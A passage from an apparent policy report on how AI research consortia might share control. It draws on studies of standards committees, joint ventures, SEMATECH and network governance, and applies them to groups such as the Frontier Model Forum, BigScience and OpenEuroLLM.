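Partners can also bargain. If changes to a proposal resolve half of the objections, each partner's acceptance rate rises from 90% to 95%. Ten partners would then unanimously approve 60% of proposals, and twenty would approve 36%. But a change that satisfies one partner can upset another. Partners may also learn that objecting gets them concessions, and start objecting to proposals they would have accepted.

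### How much delay does conflict cause?

Simcoe measured the effect of this kind of conflict at the IETF, whose early members were mainly academic and government researchers. As the internet became commercial in the 1990s, companies joined in large numbers and had much more to gain from getting their own technology into a standard. Microsoft and AOL, for example, submitted rival proposals for instant messaging while they were competing in that market.

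Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that working groups considered between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. He measured commercial interest by the share of email domains on each group's mailing list that were .com or .net in the year before a draft arrived, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Commercial committees might take longer than academic ones because their technical problems are harder. To account for this, Simcoe also looked at the IETF's informational and experimental papers, which go through the same publication process as standards without being endorsed as standards. Companies have little reason to fight over these papers. If commercial participation delays standards more than it delays these papers, the extra delay probably comes from companies fighting over the standard.

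Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for the other papers. In Simcoe's main estimate, each additional percentage point of commercial participation widened this gap by 7.8 days. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of extra delay for a typical standard.

The estimate varies a lot with the method. It falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same working group, and to 4.2 when he uses only standards. It rises to 12.3 when he corrects for the possibility that controversial standards ended up as unendorsed papers. All four estimates are statistically significant, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size. The effect was largest for software close to the user, where companies were innovating fastest, and roughly zero in some other areas.

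Drafts with academic or non-profit authors were delayed about five months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade. A large company can give way in one committee in return for support in another, whereas a university researcher may care about only one standard. A small safety laboratory in a consortium of large AI companies could face the same disadvantage, but the result is not robust. When drafts are compared within the same working group, the extra delay falls to about three months and is no longer statistically significant.

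Commercial participation is only a proxy for conflict, and the main estimate leaves out drafts that the IETF never published. More importantly, Simcoe compared consensus committees only with each other. His results show that commercial conflict slows consensus, but not whether a dominant company would have produced standards faster or whether those standards would have been any good. These delays also occurred under rough consensus, where no single member has a formal veto, so a consortium that requires unanimity could plausibly do worse.

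Simcoe's theoretical model suggests that large groups have better prospects than the unanimity arithmetic implies. Each committee member sponsors a design, the designs improve over time, and a sponsor can offer concessions to win the others over. Some delay is useful because it gives a better design time to appear. Delay becomes excessive only if winning brings private benefits and making concessions also involves losses. In a very large committee the excess disappears, because each member's chance of winning is so small that holding out is hardly worthwhile. This result assumes that members are equally strong. A large consortium with two powerful rivals would probably behave more like a committee of two.

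### Can waiting select the better proposal?

Farrell and Simcoe study a case in which no concessions are possible. Two partners propose different designs, and nothing happens until one gives in. Economists call this a war of attrition. Each partner knows the quality of its own design but not of its rival's. When the partners adopt a design of quality *q*, its sponsor receives *Wq* and the other partner receives *Lq*, where *W* is larger than *L*. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as

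*v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*

so *v* is 1 if winning is worth twice as much as losing.

A partner's payoff depends only on its rival's design if it gives in, but on its own design if it holds out and wins. A partner with a better design therefore gains more by waiting, so the partner with the worse design gives in first. The delay thus selects the better design, even though neither partner can prove to the other how good its design is.

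This screening can be expensive. By the time a partner with a design of quality *q* gives in, the value of an agreement has shrunk to a fraction

*δ*(*q*) = [*K*(*q*)/*μ*]<sup>*v*</sup>

of what it was at the start. Here *μ* is the average quality of a design, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average which comes from designs at least as good as *q*. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the fraction is (1 − *q*²)<sup>*v*</sup>. With *v* at 1, a partner whose design has a quality of 0.5 gives in after the delay has destroyed a quarter of the value. If the worse design has a quality of 0.9, the delay destroys 81%. The dispute is longest when both designs are excellent and it hardly matters which one the partners choose.

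Farrell and Simcoe compare waiting with choosing at random immediately, and with letting the dispute run for a while before a neutral party picks a design without knowing which is better. With the same invented range of qualities, their formulas give the averages below for the quality of the adopted design, after subtracting the loss from delay. Choosing the better design immediately would score 0.67.

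| Winning is worth | Wait until one partner gives in | Choose at random immediately | Wait, then a neutral party chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much as losing | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Twice as much | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Three times as much | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

When partners care only slightly about who wins, waiting works nearly as well as having perfect information. When winning is worth three times as much as losing, they would do better tossing a coin. The neutral party helps most then, because it lets the worst designs drop out but prevents a long fight between the good ones.

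Two of Farrell and Simcoe's assumptions limit how far this applies to AI research. The first is that either design is better than no agreement, which makes a coin toss fairly safe. That may be true of a data format, but it's dangerous to assume when a committee is deciding whether to release a model. The second is that partners hold out only because their designs are good. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so waiting may favour the large firms' proposals. Similarly, a laboratory with plenty of money and its own computers can outlast a poorer partner with a better idea.

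### Why physicists can share control

Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum (2002), in *The organization of scientific collaborations*, statistically sorted 53 collaborations between institutions in physics and related sciences into four types, ranging from bureaucratic to participatory. Particle physics experiments were overwhelmingly participatory, with little bureaucracy. The other three types mostly brought together people from several disciplines. Chompalov and colleagues conclude that the popular image of informal, collective science comes largely from particle physics, and that it's wrong to assume other collaborations work the same way.

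They also found that leadership was more decentralised and organisation less formal when the partners depended more on each other to collect data, analyse it and communicate the results. This may be because a partner whose contribution is essential can stop the project by withholding it, so the others have to consult that partner whatever the rules are.

Interdependence can't be enough to make consensus work, though, because companies that share a training run would depend on each other too. Particle physicists also share a discipline, which helps them judge each other's arguments, and they usually have no product to sell. CERN's founding convention requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, so an institute can't keep a discovery for its own commercial use. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, vested interest is low. Physicists can still compete for prestige or want the experiment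 to use their own equipment, but losing such an argument is unlikely to threaten their institute's survival.

Members of a collaboration can also decide the main questions together and leave much of the rest to smaller groups. In ALICE, one of CERN's big experiments, a Collaboration Board makes policy and the Management and Finance Boards below it supervise, according to the particle physics magazine Symmetry.

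Shrum, Genuth and Chompalov base their book *Structures of Scientific Collaboration* (2007) on the same database of 53 projects. They find that scientists claim to hate bureaucracy but that most collaborations use it constructively. Formal rules reduce the need for trust and let participants keep the independence they value. Trust was not necessarily associated with success. This is encouraging for AI companies, which may never trust each other much, because clear rules about who approves what might partly make up for that.

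Such companies should probably expect a lot of rules. In *How experiments begin*, an earlier article on the same projects, Genuth, Chompalov and Shrum (2000) found that collaborations that had more trouble forming became more formal in their organisation and management. These findings show where researchers adopted participatory leadership, which is weaker evidence for copying it than proof that participatory projects produced better science than bureaucratic ones would be.

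### Is consensus worth the delay?

The usual arguments for consensus are that it protects minorities, makes partners more committed and exposes mistakes. These benefits are real, but each depends on the circumstances.

Unanimity protects a minority only if it wants to leave things as they are. Suppose ten partners are funding a line of research, and each independently has a 10% chance of wanting to end it. If all ten must agree to renew the funding, it ends 65% of the time. If all ten must agree to end it, the chance that it ends is one in ten billion. Both rules require unanimity, but the first favors partners who want to end the funding and the second favors those who want to continue it, so what happens without an agreement can matter more than the voting rule.

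The argument about commitment is strongest when nobody can enforce a decision. A company that loses a vote on a voluntary standard can ignore the standard. Farrell and Simcoe cite work by Maggi and Morelli showing that unanimity can be the best voting rule when members have to enforce their own agreements. Research partners normally have a contract, so they rely less on consensus to secure commitment. But a contract can't easily make a reluctant partner assign its best people, and an outvoted partner may keep good ideas to itself, as Ophelia's managers did when Lear controlled their project.

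Still, a partner can agree to something without being committed to it. Falstaff and Macbeth both accepted certification for their wireless circuits but understood it differently. A partner may also give in because it's tired of arguing, so silence at the end of a long meeting is poor evidence of support, especially from a small organisation that can't absorb further delay.

If ten partners each have a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will spot it. They could object under any voting rule, but under unanimity the others can't ignore them. But if each partner also wrongly objects to 5% of sound proposals, the group will block 40% of them. Both figures assume that the partners judge independently. AI laboratories that train similar models and use similar tests may all miss the same flaw, in which case adding more of them adds vetoes without much more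 scrutiny. An outsider who uses different methods could be more useful than several additional members.

### Making consensus faster

A deadline works only if something definite happens when it passes. Farrell and Simcoe point out that partners who threaten to abandon the effort may not mean it, since they can start again the next day. And if a missed deadline changes nothing, anyone who prefers that outcome only has to wait. A better rule passes the decision to a neutral party after a fixed time. Partners should agree on this rule before they make their proposals, because those who know they have good designs will want a longer contest.

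Even then, formal random choice gives partners more reason to submit weak designs if those designs have a decent chance of being picked. A neutral expert who can reject poor proposals would reduce this problem, but rival laboratories may struggle to find one.

Simplifying final approval may save little time. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* measured how long the IETF took to produce its published documents. They took three years and four months on average, including two years and ten months in the working group, some of which was presumably spent on useful engineering. The wider consensus check and the steering group's review took only three to four months.

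Delegation reduces the number of decisions on which everyone must agree. If ten partners must approve five proposals unanimously and each partner accepts each proposal with probability 0.9, the chance that all five pass is only 0.5%. If two-member panels decide four of the proposals, also unanimously, the chance rises to 15%. This gain depends on whether the delegated questions are really technical. Even the choice of a data format can matter to the whole project if one partner's software can't read it, and a panel that decides which experiments to run first may settle the project's direction before the full board discusses it. Members who don't sit on a panel therefore need a way to bring a decision back to the board, ideally one that requires a couple of supporters so that a single objector can't reopen every decision.

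A supermajority fallback is the most direct way to keep a lone objector from blocking a decision. In the earlier example, replacing unanimity with a two-thirds vote raises the pass rate for ten partners from 35% to 99%. It may also speed up decisions that never reach a vote, because an objector who expects to lose has more reason to compromise. But the majority has less reason to listen to objectors. ISO's requirement to try to resolve negative votes is meant to prevent this, though a majority in a hurry could easily treat it as a formality. A partner that owns most of the computers may also ignore a vote it loses, which is one reason consortia consider giving larger contributors more votes.

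Giving partners less to disagree about may work better than these remedies, which all limit what partners can do when they disagree. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that rules on licensing intellectual property can reduce vested interest, and therefore the delay, while the group still selects the better design. They find that this need not weaken the incentive to improve proposals, and can even strengthen it when vested interest is high. An AI consortium could do this by giving every member the same access to the results, whichever member's method it adopts. A company whose method is adopted would still have a head start, because its engineers would already know how to use it.

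## When should one partner or a separate organisation hold the lead?

A consortium can avoid handovers and long negotiations by giving one party the lead for the whole project. That party might be a member, probably the one with the most computers or the strongest engineers, or an organisation that the members create for the purpose. A leading member already knows the work but also has its own interests. A new organisation has no products that compete with the members', but it usually has to get its money, staff and expertise from them.

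### The case for a dominant partner

The simplest argument for a dominant partner is that it can make decisions quickly. If a hardware fault interrupts a training run, one laboratory can decide within hours whether to restart from the last saved copy or change the settings first. If the decision has to wait a week for a committee to meet, the processors are idle during that time.

Responsibility is also clearer when one partner leads. Falstaff and Macbeth misunderstood each other about certifying their wireless circuits, and the mistake went uncorrected because neither firm had the job of settling the question. A dominant partner can make the same mistake, but everyone knows that partner was responsible for catching it.

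The third argument is that some choices work only in combination. Suppose four partners each design one part of a system and can follow either of two equally good conventions. If they choose independently, all four parts will match only one time in eight, whereas a single designer can make them match every time. Partners can talk to each other first, but a large AI model involves too many linked choices about data, software and hardware to hold a meeting about each one.

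All three arguments assume that the leader knows enough to decide well. Lear fully controlled the Web Services project but still missed the solution that Ophelia's managers kept to themselves.

### What joint ventures reveal

The best-known evidence for dominant-partner control comes from business joint ventures, meaning jointly owned companies. Killing (1983), in *Strategies for Joint Venture Success*, examined 37 of them, mostly between North American and Western European companies, and found that ventures managed by both parents did worse than those managed by one. Beamish and Lupton (2009), in *Managing Joint Ventures*, summarise his advice: parents should share control only when the venture can't succeed without the resources and capabilities of both.

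To measure performance, Killing asked managers how satisfied they were and checked whether the parents had liquidated or heavily reorganised the venture because it performed poorly. Hatfield and Pearce (1998) note that the second measure still requires someone to judge whether poor performance was the reason. Shared management may also be partly a result of poor performance rather than its cause, since a parent that is happy with a venture may leave it alone and start sending its own managers only when things go wrong.

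Beamish and Lupton raise a more basic objection, asking why a firm would enter a joint venture if it didn't want its partner to provide and manage the resources it was looking for. This is a good question, but they treat providing resources and managing them as the same thing. A company may want a partner's patents or customers without wanting its managers. The objection is stronger in AI research, where much of what a partner offers is its staff's judgement, which they can't easily contribute while taking orders from someone else.

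Later studies found different results in different places. According to Beamish and Lupton's review, a 1985 study by Beamish favoured shared control for ventures in less developed countries, while a 1997 study by Ding found that American–Chinese ventures did better when the foreign parent was dominant. Results can also differ between the parents. Luo, Shenkar and Nyaw (2001), in *A dual parent perspective on control and performance in international joint ventures*, found that for foreign parents in China, performance was related to both overall control and control of specific activities, while for Chinese parents it was related only to the latter.

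Most of this research concerns ventures with two partners. García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Ariño (2003), in *Effectiveness of Dyadic and Multi-Party Joint Ventures*, compared 44 two-partner ventures with 36 larger ones, all including a Spanish company. They expected dominance by one partner to help more in the larger groups. With more members, each is more tempted to let the others do the work, and it's hard to punish one without hurting the rest. A partner with a large stake has a reason to make sure the others contribute.

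García-Canal and his co-authors called a partner dominant if it held over half of the shares, or a much bigger share than anyone else. One company in each venture rated, from 0 to 6, how fully the venture had met its goals. In ventures with more than two partners, having a dominant partner was associated with more success, though only at the 10% significance level. The association wasn't significant in two-partner ventures, and they concluded that dominance matters mainly in larger groups.

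Their estimates don't really support that conclusion. The estimated effect of a dominant partner was 0.92 in the larger ventures and 0.85 in the two-partner ones, in standard deviations of the success that their model leaves unexplained. Both estimates are very uncertain, so the gap between them is almost meaningless. The first estimate also comes from a model with twelve variables fitted to 36 ventures.

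The difference was bigger for hiring the venture's chief executive from a partner company, which was strongly associated with success in the larger ventures (1.86) but hardly at all in pairs (0.08). However, the paper's table of averages gives 1.7 for this yes-or-no variable, which can't be higher than 1, so either the table or the data contains a mistake.

Shares also don't always show who runs a venture. In Killing's research, one parent managed a venture alone with only 24% of its shares. García-Canal and his co-authors heard from only one partner per venture, so their result may partly reflect companies being pleased with ventures they control.

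### Dividing control by expertise

Hill and Hellriegel (1994), in *Critical Contingencies in Joint Venture Management*, argue that comparing dominant control with shared control is incomplete, because a parent can have a lot of control over one function and very little over another. Under this split control, one parent might run the factory while the other handles sales. Researchers who use only two categories have to classify it as either dominant or shared.

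Choi and Beamish (2004), in *Split management control and international joint venture performance*, sorted joint ventures in Korea into four types, according to whether the parents split control, shared it, or left it mainly to the multinational or to the local partner. Ventures with split control performed best, and the other three types did not differ in performance. Choi and Beamish recommend that each partner control the activities that match its own strengths.

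This might explain some of the earlier disagreement. If researchers count split ventures as shared, sharing will look good in a sample with many split ventures and mediocre in a sample with few. But this doesn't explain why Killing found that shared ventures did worse than dominant ones, since shared and dominant ventures performed equally well in Korea.

In *Parent Control and Joint Venture Performance*, Choi (2007) studied 71 Korean manufacturing ventures with American, Japanese or European parents. The ventures did better when the foreign parents had more control over activities in which they had an advantage. As in the earlier study, the researchers didn't assign control at random. Part of the result could be because parents who can agree on who is better at what probably get along well in other ways too.

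Split control also needs activities that partners can separate. A factory and a sales department affect each other, but they can agree on quantities and prices and otherwise work independently. In AI, one laboratory could probably run the data centre while another designs tests for dangerous abilities. It would be harder to put one in charge of training data and another in charge of how the model behaves, because the data largely determines the behaviour. If the laboratory in charge of behaviour finds that the model gives dangerous advice, the remedy may be to remove some of the training data, so the partners need to know in advance who makes that decision.

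### Why innovative collaborations might be different

The joint-venture studies are kinder to dominance than Davis and Eisenhardt's study is, and there are several possible reasons.

Joint-venture researchers usually ask who manages a venture in general, so they can't detect rotation. If one parent led a venture for two years and the other led it for the next two, researchers would probably classify it as shared, along with ventures in which the parents argued over everything.

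The work also differs. Many joint ventures make or sell things that at least one parent already understands, and that experience gives the parent a good claim to lead. Davis and Eisenhardt chose projects in which partners had to combine technologies in new ways, so nobody had done the job before. Joint ventures may not be very good at such work under any leader. Beamish and Lupton cite research by Nicholls-Nixon and Woo, who found that firms using joint ventures in fields with rapidly changing technology produced fewer patents, perhaps because partners were slow to trust each other or because the research was riskier.

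Success also means different things for joint ventures and research projects. The end of a joint venture may be a sign of failure, but research projects are supposed to end. Satisfaction is an even more misleading measure if only one parent is asked. Lear's people rated E-Commerce Tools higher than Mercutio's did, so surveying only Lear would have made dominance look better than surveying only Mercutio.

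An AI project includes both well-understood and open-ended work. Keeping a large cluster of processors running is difficult, but experienced companies know how to do it, and a dominant partner seems fine for that. Finding a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users is much more open-ended, and a leader who settles on one method too early could waste everyone's time.

Rivals have a further reason to hesitate before putting one of themselves in charge. Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, found that joint ventures were significantly less likely to survive if the partners competed outside them. A dominant partner that sells competing products has the means and motive to steer the joint work in its own favour. The partners could instead let a non-competitor lead. Choi and Beamish found no venture in their sample that the parents had handed to an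 independent third party, and describe the practice as highly unusual. However, it's common in medical research consortia, which typically have more members.

### Three ways to run a network

Provan and Kenis (2008), in *Modes of Network Governance*, offer the most widely used account of when to create a separate organisation. They consider networks of three or more independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own, which is close to our definition of a consortium. They describe three forms of governance. In the first, the members run the network themselves. In the second, one member acts as lead organisation and makes the main decisions, much like a dominant partner. In the third, a separate administrative organisation, which we have been calling a neutral administrator, coordinates the network. It can range from one person to a fully staffed office.

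They argue that the best form depends on four conditions, as follows.

| Condition | Members run it | Lead organisation | Neutral administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread among members | Sparse, and mostly between the leader and each member | Moderate, with members monitoring the administrator |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
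| Need for central skills | Low | Moderate | High |

Provan and Kenis use "trust" to mean how widely trust is spread across the network, not how strong it is between any two members. This spread is related to the network's size, because twenty members form 190 pairs and can't all know each other well. If one of the members leads, 19 relationships are enough to connect them all, and a separate administrator needs 20.

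Central skills are those the network as a whole needs but its members may lack, such as raising money, dealing with government or coordinating many projects. The network needs them more when members' tasks depend heavily on each other.

The entry on goals is based on Provan and Kenis's view that an administrator needs more agreement among members than a lead organisation does, even though one might expect members who disagree to want a neutral party. They reason that an administrator relies on members who are committed enough to take part in the network and support it, whereas a lead organisation can do most of the work and make the important decisions itself.

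These are propositions rather than test results. Provan and Kenis don't say how much weight to give each condition, which matters because the conditions can easily favour different forms.

### Applying the conditions to two AI projects

Suppose three laboratories want to develop better methods for detecting deception in AI models. The group is small, its members agree on the goal, and each can run its own experiments and share the results. If their researchers already trust each other, all four conditions favour letting the members run the project themselves. A part-time coordinator could arrange the meetings.

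If three laboratories have to test their methods on one another's unreleased models, the project needs secure computers, rules about who can see what, and someone to check that people follow them. Each laboratory may object to a rival doing this work. They would then have good reason to hire a small separate organisation to manage access, while continuing to choose the research themselves.

Suppose that twenty organisations want to build a large model together. Some are AI companies, some are universities, and some are public laboratories that mainly want a model for science. There are too many of them to decide everything together, and few have worked with most of the others. A company that hopes to sell services and a university that hopes to publish may disagree about what the model should do and who should have it. The group also needs a lot of skill at the centre, because all the parts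 of a training run have to work at once.

Size and the need for central skills both favour an administrator, while low trust and disagreement about goals favour a lead organisation. The framework can't resolve this conflict. An administrator with a dozen staff can run meetings and check invoices, but to train a frontier model it would have to recruit an experienced engineering team and obtain an enormous amount of compute, in effect becoming a new AI company. A leading laboratory already has both, but if it led the consortium, the other nineteen members would be paying to strengthen a competitor.

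A sensible compromise might be to give a capable laboratory control of training for a fixed period, while an administrator holds the money and keeps its own copies of the records, the saved model and enough documentation for another team to continue. Members could then replace the laboratory without starting again. This would require some agreement on goals, so the twenty members should decide who gets the finished model before they spend much on building it. If they can't agree, a smaller consortium would probably work better than a more elaborate structure.

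### SEMATECH

The most famous example of rivals creating a separate research organisation is SEMATECH, which fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded in 1987. Japanese companies had been taking over their markets, and the Americans had fallen behind in manufacturing. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members together roughly matched it. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a $1 million minimum and a $15 million maximum.

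A separate organisation with its own factory in Austin, Texas, meant that chip makers didn't have to send their engineers to a competitor's plant, which few would have wanted to do. It also let the government support the industry without appearing to pick a winner.

SEMATECH had its own management, first under Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel. But executives from the member companies sat on its board, and the companies' technical experts advised on which projects to fund. So the members still set the agenda together, and SEMATECH's managers had influence mainly through what they proposed and how they carried out the agenda.

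SEMATECH originally planned to develop advanced manufacturing processes that every member could use. But these processes were among the members' most valuable secrets, and companies with good ones didn't want to share them. Within a few years, SEMATECH had shifted most of its effort to helping suppliers of manufacturing equipment and materials. All the members bought from these suppliers, so they could all benefit from better machines without telling each other much.

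Farrell and Simcoe's theory would predict something like this. A joint manufacturing process creates winners and losers, while better equipment from an outside supplier creates far fewer, so the members had less to fight over. An AI consortium might similarly drift from building models together towards safer chips, secure data centres or shared testing tools. These could be very useful, but a member who joined to help build a model didn't pay for them.

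Some of SEMATECH's members had this complaint. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris left a year later. Critics among them questioned whether membership was worth the fees and objected to the move away from process development. This change also gave members less reason to stay, because non-members could still buy the better equipment once suppliers put it on the market.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, estimated how SEMATECH membership affected companies' research spending. They reasoned that spending should rise if SEMATECH mainly committed its members to research that each would otherwise have left to others, and fall if it mainly let them share results and avoid duplication. They compared members with other American chip companies over time and estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' total R&D spending by about $300 million a year.

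They read this as support for the sharing explanation, which is reasonable because fourteen companies that each spend money on the same equipment problem can save a lot by working on it once. But the estimate only measures spending, so we can't use it to judge whether the companies learned as much as before. The members also weren't a random selection of chip companies, and something else could have affected their spending after 1987. Even if the saving was entirely efficient, the comparison is with having no SEMATECH, so we still don't know whether a consortium led by Intel or IBM would have saved more.

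If several frontier AI laboratories stop running their own safety tests because a joint body runs them instead, they avoid duplicated spending but lose the chance that one laboratory will notice a problem the others missed.

### Is a neutral administrator really neutral?

An administrator can treat every member fairly and still depend on some more than others. At SEMATECH, the largest contributors could pay fifteen times as much as the smallest. Managers knew, without being told, that losing one of them would harm the consortium far more than losing a small firm.

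Staff on loan from members bring current knowledge that an administrator needs, but they expect to return to their employers. An engineer who has to compare her own company's method with a competitor's has a conflict of interest, even if she tries to be fair. Permanent staff avoid this conflict but can lose touch with the field, which in AI could happen within months.

An administrator's dependence on laboratories for information may be the hardest to remove. If it can't judge a laboratory's request for more compute, it has only formal authority over that request. Owning the records helps only if the administrator employs people who can understand them.

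The Biomarkers Consortium is a more encouraging case. It brings together drug companies, patient groups, university researchers and two American government agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to develop biological measurements for testing drugs. Knight, Cutcher-Gershenfeld and Mittleman (2015), in *The Art of Managing Complex Collaborations*, interviewed 36 of its senior leaders and credit its dedicated staff with keeping up momentum and applying clear guidelines as projects passed through decision points. The staff worked for a foundation outside both government and industry, and the members had chosen a subject on which the drug companies didn't compete.

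However, the staff didn't really lead, because every founding member could veto any project for any reason, and teams that evaluated or carried out projects had to include representatives of all the founders. An executive committee could change the rules, and did so after people from the FDA and industry asked whether they could consult colleagues at their own organisations about a project. The original confidentiality policy had left this unclear. In this report's terms, the consortium approved projects by consensus, and a neutral administrator managed the process.

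Nobody had ever used the veto. Knight and his co-authors say it was nevertheless crucial, because the government agencies couldn't have joined without some way to refuse projects that conflicted with their duties. The staff may also have learned which projects would provoke a veto and never proposed them, which an outsider can't easily distinguish from real agreement. The evidence may also be biased in the consortium's favour, because the interviewees led it, it was one that survived, and Mittleman had previously directed the NIH's programme of partnerships with industry.

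Even an administrator that is neutral between members has an interest in its own survival. If it exists to train a model, its managers may be reluctant to recommend stopping, whichever member asks them to. This bias wouldn't show up in disputes between members, because it affects them all in the same way. Members can check for favouritism by looking at whether the administrator ever rules against its largest contributor, but to detect a bias towards continuing, they would also need to look at whether it has ever recommended doing less.

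### Delegating authority and taking it back

Partners can choose different leaders for different situations. Drug alliances often delegate decisions to a joint steering committee, whose members come from both companies and decide by consensus. Reuer and Devarakonda (2013), in *Mechanisms of Hybrid Governance*, studied how contracts delegate authority to such committees in alliances that don't create a jointly owned company.

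If the committee deadlocks, the contract may give the disputed decision to one of the partners. Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid administrative interfaces*, call this authority reversion. They found that biopharmaceutical partners were more likely to delegate authority to a committee when they had more to coordinate, and more likely to provide for reversion when a deadlock would be costly. The findings cover which contracts companies write, not whether alliances with reversion performed better, though experienced companies seem to consider it worth having.

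A contract clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Steering Committee Clause in Contracts* gives Xencor, a biotechnology company, the final say in some disputes with its manufacturing partner. The companies' chief executives must first try in good faith to settle a dispute. If they fail, Xencor's chief executive decides, provided the dispute is about Xencor's drug or the process for making it. He can't decide about the partner's factory or production schedule, or make the partner take on costs that the agreement didn't anticipate.

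Reversion can undermine the discussion that comes before it, because a partner that will win any deadlock has little reason to compromise. The limit on extra costs is probably more useful than a duty to consider the other side's view in good faith, which is difficult to enforce. The limit stops the partner with the final say from making the other pay for its decision.

A consortium of three laboratories could use the same approach to settle a dispute about restarting an interrupted training run. A joint committee might have two days to agree. If it failed, the laboratory that operates the computers would decide, within an approved budget. This would be a poor rule for deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, because the laboratory making the decision might also gain the most from releasing it. In a consortium of twenty members, authority could revert to the administrator instead,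 if it has staff who understand the question.

Members can also take back what they have delegated to an administrator. They should probably keep that right in case the administrator performs badly, but using it often would be a mistake. Aghion and Tirole's argument about agents who expect to be overruled applies here too. If members reverse every decision they dislike, the administrator's best people will stop preparing proposals carefully, and some will eventually leave.

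## How do today's AI consortia divide control?

AI consortia are younger than most of the alliances that management scholars have studied, and some began research before they had finished writing their rules. They also differ a lot in what their members share. Members of the Frontier Model Forum cooperate on safety but build their models separately. BigScience built one large model on a public supercomputer, and OpenEuroLLM is using several public supercomputers to build a family of models. The goal of Project Tapestry is for its partners to train a common model while each keeps its own version.

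### The Frontier Model Forum

Leading AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for AI safety and security. In June 2025, its *Membership* page listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are direct competitors, so the Forum is probably the closest thing frontier companies have to a permanent consortium.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, executive director Chris Meserole leads the Forum, and an operating board of member representatives oversees it. The members fund it through fees, and it doesn't lobby. This makes it a neutral administrator that answers to the companies it serves. *Our mission* doesn't include the board's voting rule, so we can't tell whether one company could block a study that might embarrass it.

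Outsiders have less say than the founding companies in the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Our purpose*, from the 2023 launch, promised an advisory board of people with a range of backgrounds to help guide strategy. But it left the charter, governance and funding to the founding companies, whose decisions the advisers can't veto.

The Forum also has no obvious power over its members' models. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, member companies must have safety reviews throughout a model's life and be able to delay or suspend deployment of their own models. This condition doesn't give the Forum or a competitor the right to stop a company's deployment.

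New members also commit to paying fees and participating for at least three years, which should discourage a company from leaving as soon as a discussion becomes awkward. But this commitment can't ensure that the company contributes anything useful, and firms of this size can probably afford the fees easily.

The members jointly oversee a shared organisation, but each controls its own compute, research and releases. They have also agreed to exchange some information about threats, which is far from running a research programme together.

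### Building models with public money

BigScience was a research workshop that the AI company Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022. More than a thousand researchers took part, many of them volunteers, in working groups on subjects such as data, model design and evaluation. They produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The French government granted them time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

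BigScience was open to almost anyone, and its working groups gave many participants influence over the model's design. Control of the main training run was necessarily much narrower. A much smaller engineering group, which included people from Hugging Face, Nvidia and Microsoft, kept the run going, and a researcher who disliked the final design couldn't start a rival one because the grant covered only one run of that size. BigScience then released the weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. Participants could leave whenever they liked and keep a copy of the model, though few could have afforded to train another.

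OpenEuroLLM is a more formal attempt to build open language models, this time for European languages. Its 20 partners include universities, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM transparent and strong AI for Europe*, the partners began work on 1 February 2025 with European Commission funding.

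The partners had to describe how they would use that money when they applied for it, so they settled much of the agenda in the application, and the Commission decided whether to accept it. A coordinator in an EU project usually deals with the Commission and collects the partners' reports, so we can't tell from the title who picks the model's design. Partners normally set their voting and exit rules in a consortium agreement, which EU projects rarely publish.

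The total budget is €37.4 million, or under €2 million per partner on average. All Global News' *Open Source LLMs and Europe's Digital Sovereignty* reports that the EU's Digital Europe Programme contributes about €20 million and that the project uses publicly funded supercomputers in Spain, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands. LUMI's *Open LLMs for transparent AI in Europe* confirms that LUMI, the Finnish machine, is one of several platforms for the project.

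Using other people's machines limits what the partners control. In the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM first year progress and next steps*, Hajič says the project met its first-year goals thanks to "especially the core partners", but still needed more compute to create the final models. Whoever allocates that compute can therefore decide how large the final models will be, whatever the 20 partners prefer. Hajič's praise for the core partners also suggests that a smaller group does much of the work. We can't tell whether that group also makes the decisions, but its members would at least know more than the other partners when a decision came up.

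Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, has questioned whether such a large consortium could be as focused as a dedicated company, according to All Global News. Relying on a core group is one possible answer to her objection, though the other partners may then wonder why they joined. (Stasenko later attended the first planning workshop for Project Tapestry, which hopes to bring together even more organisations.)

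The partners should have little to fight over when the models are released, because OpenEuroLLM promises in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* to publish its tools, training recipes and intermediate results as well as the models. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, this lowers vested interest, though partners can still disagree about who gets the budget and which languages to prioritize.

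A public supercomputer can also support a project led by one company. In June 2026, the British company Cosine signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a model called Lumen Sovereign on the Isambard-AI supercomputer (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). This looks like dominant-partner leadership, but the other companies are only customers unless they have some say over the goals or a share in the results.

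### Project Tapestry's shared base and local versions

Project Tapestry is meant to give its partners more control than they would have in either kind of project. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is its chief science adviser, and Christopher Nguyen, who runs the company Aitomatic, is its chief architect. At the launch, the AI Alliance said a board of representatives from "major contributing organizations" would govern the project.

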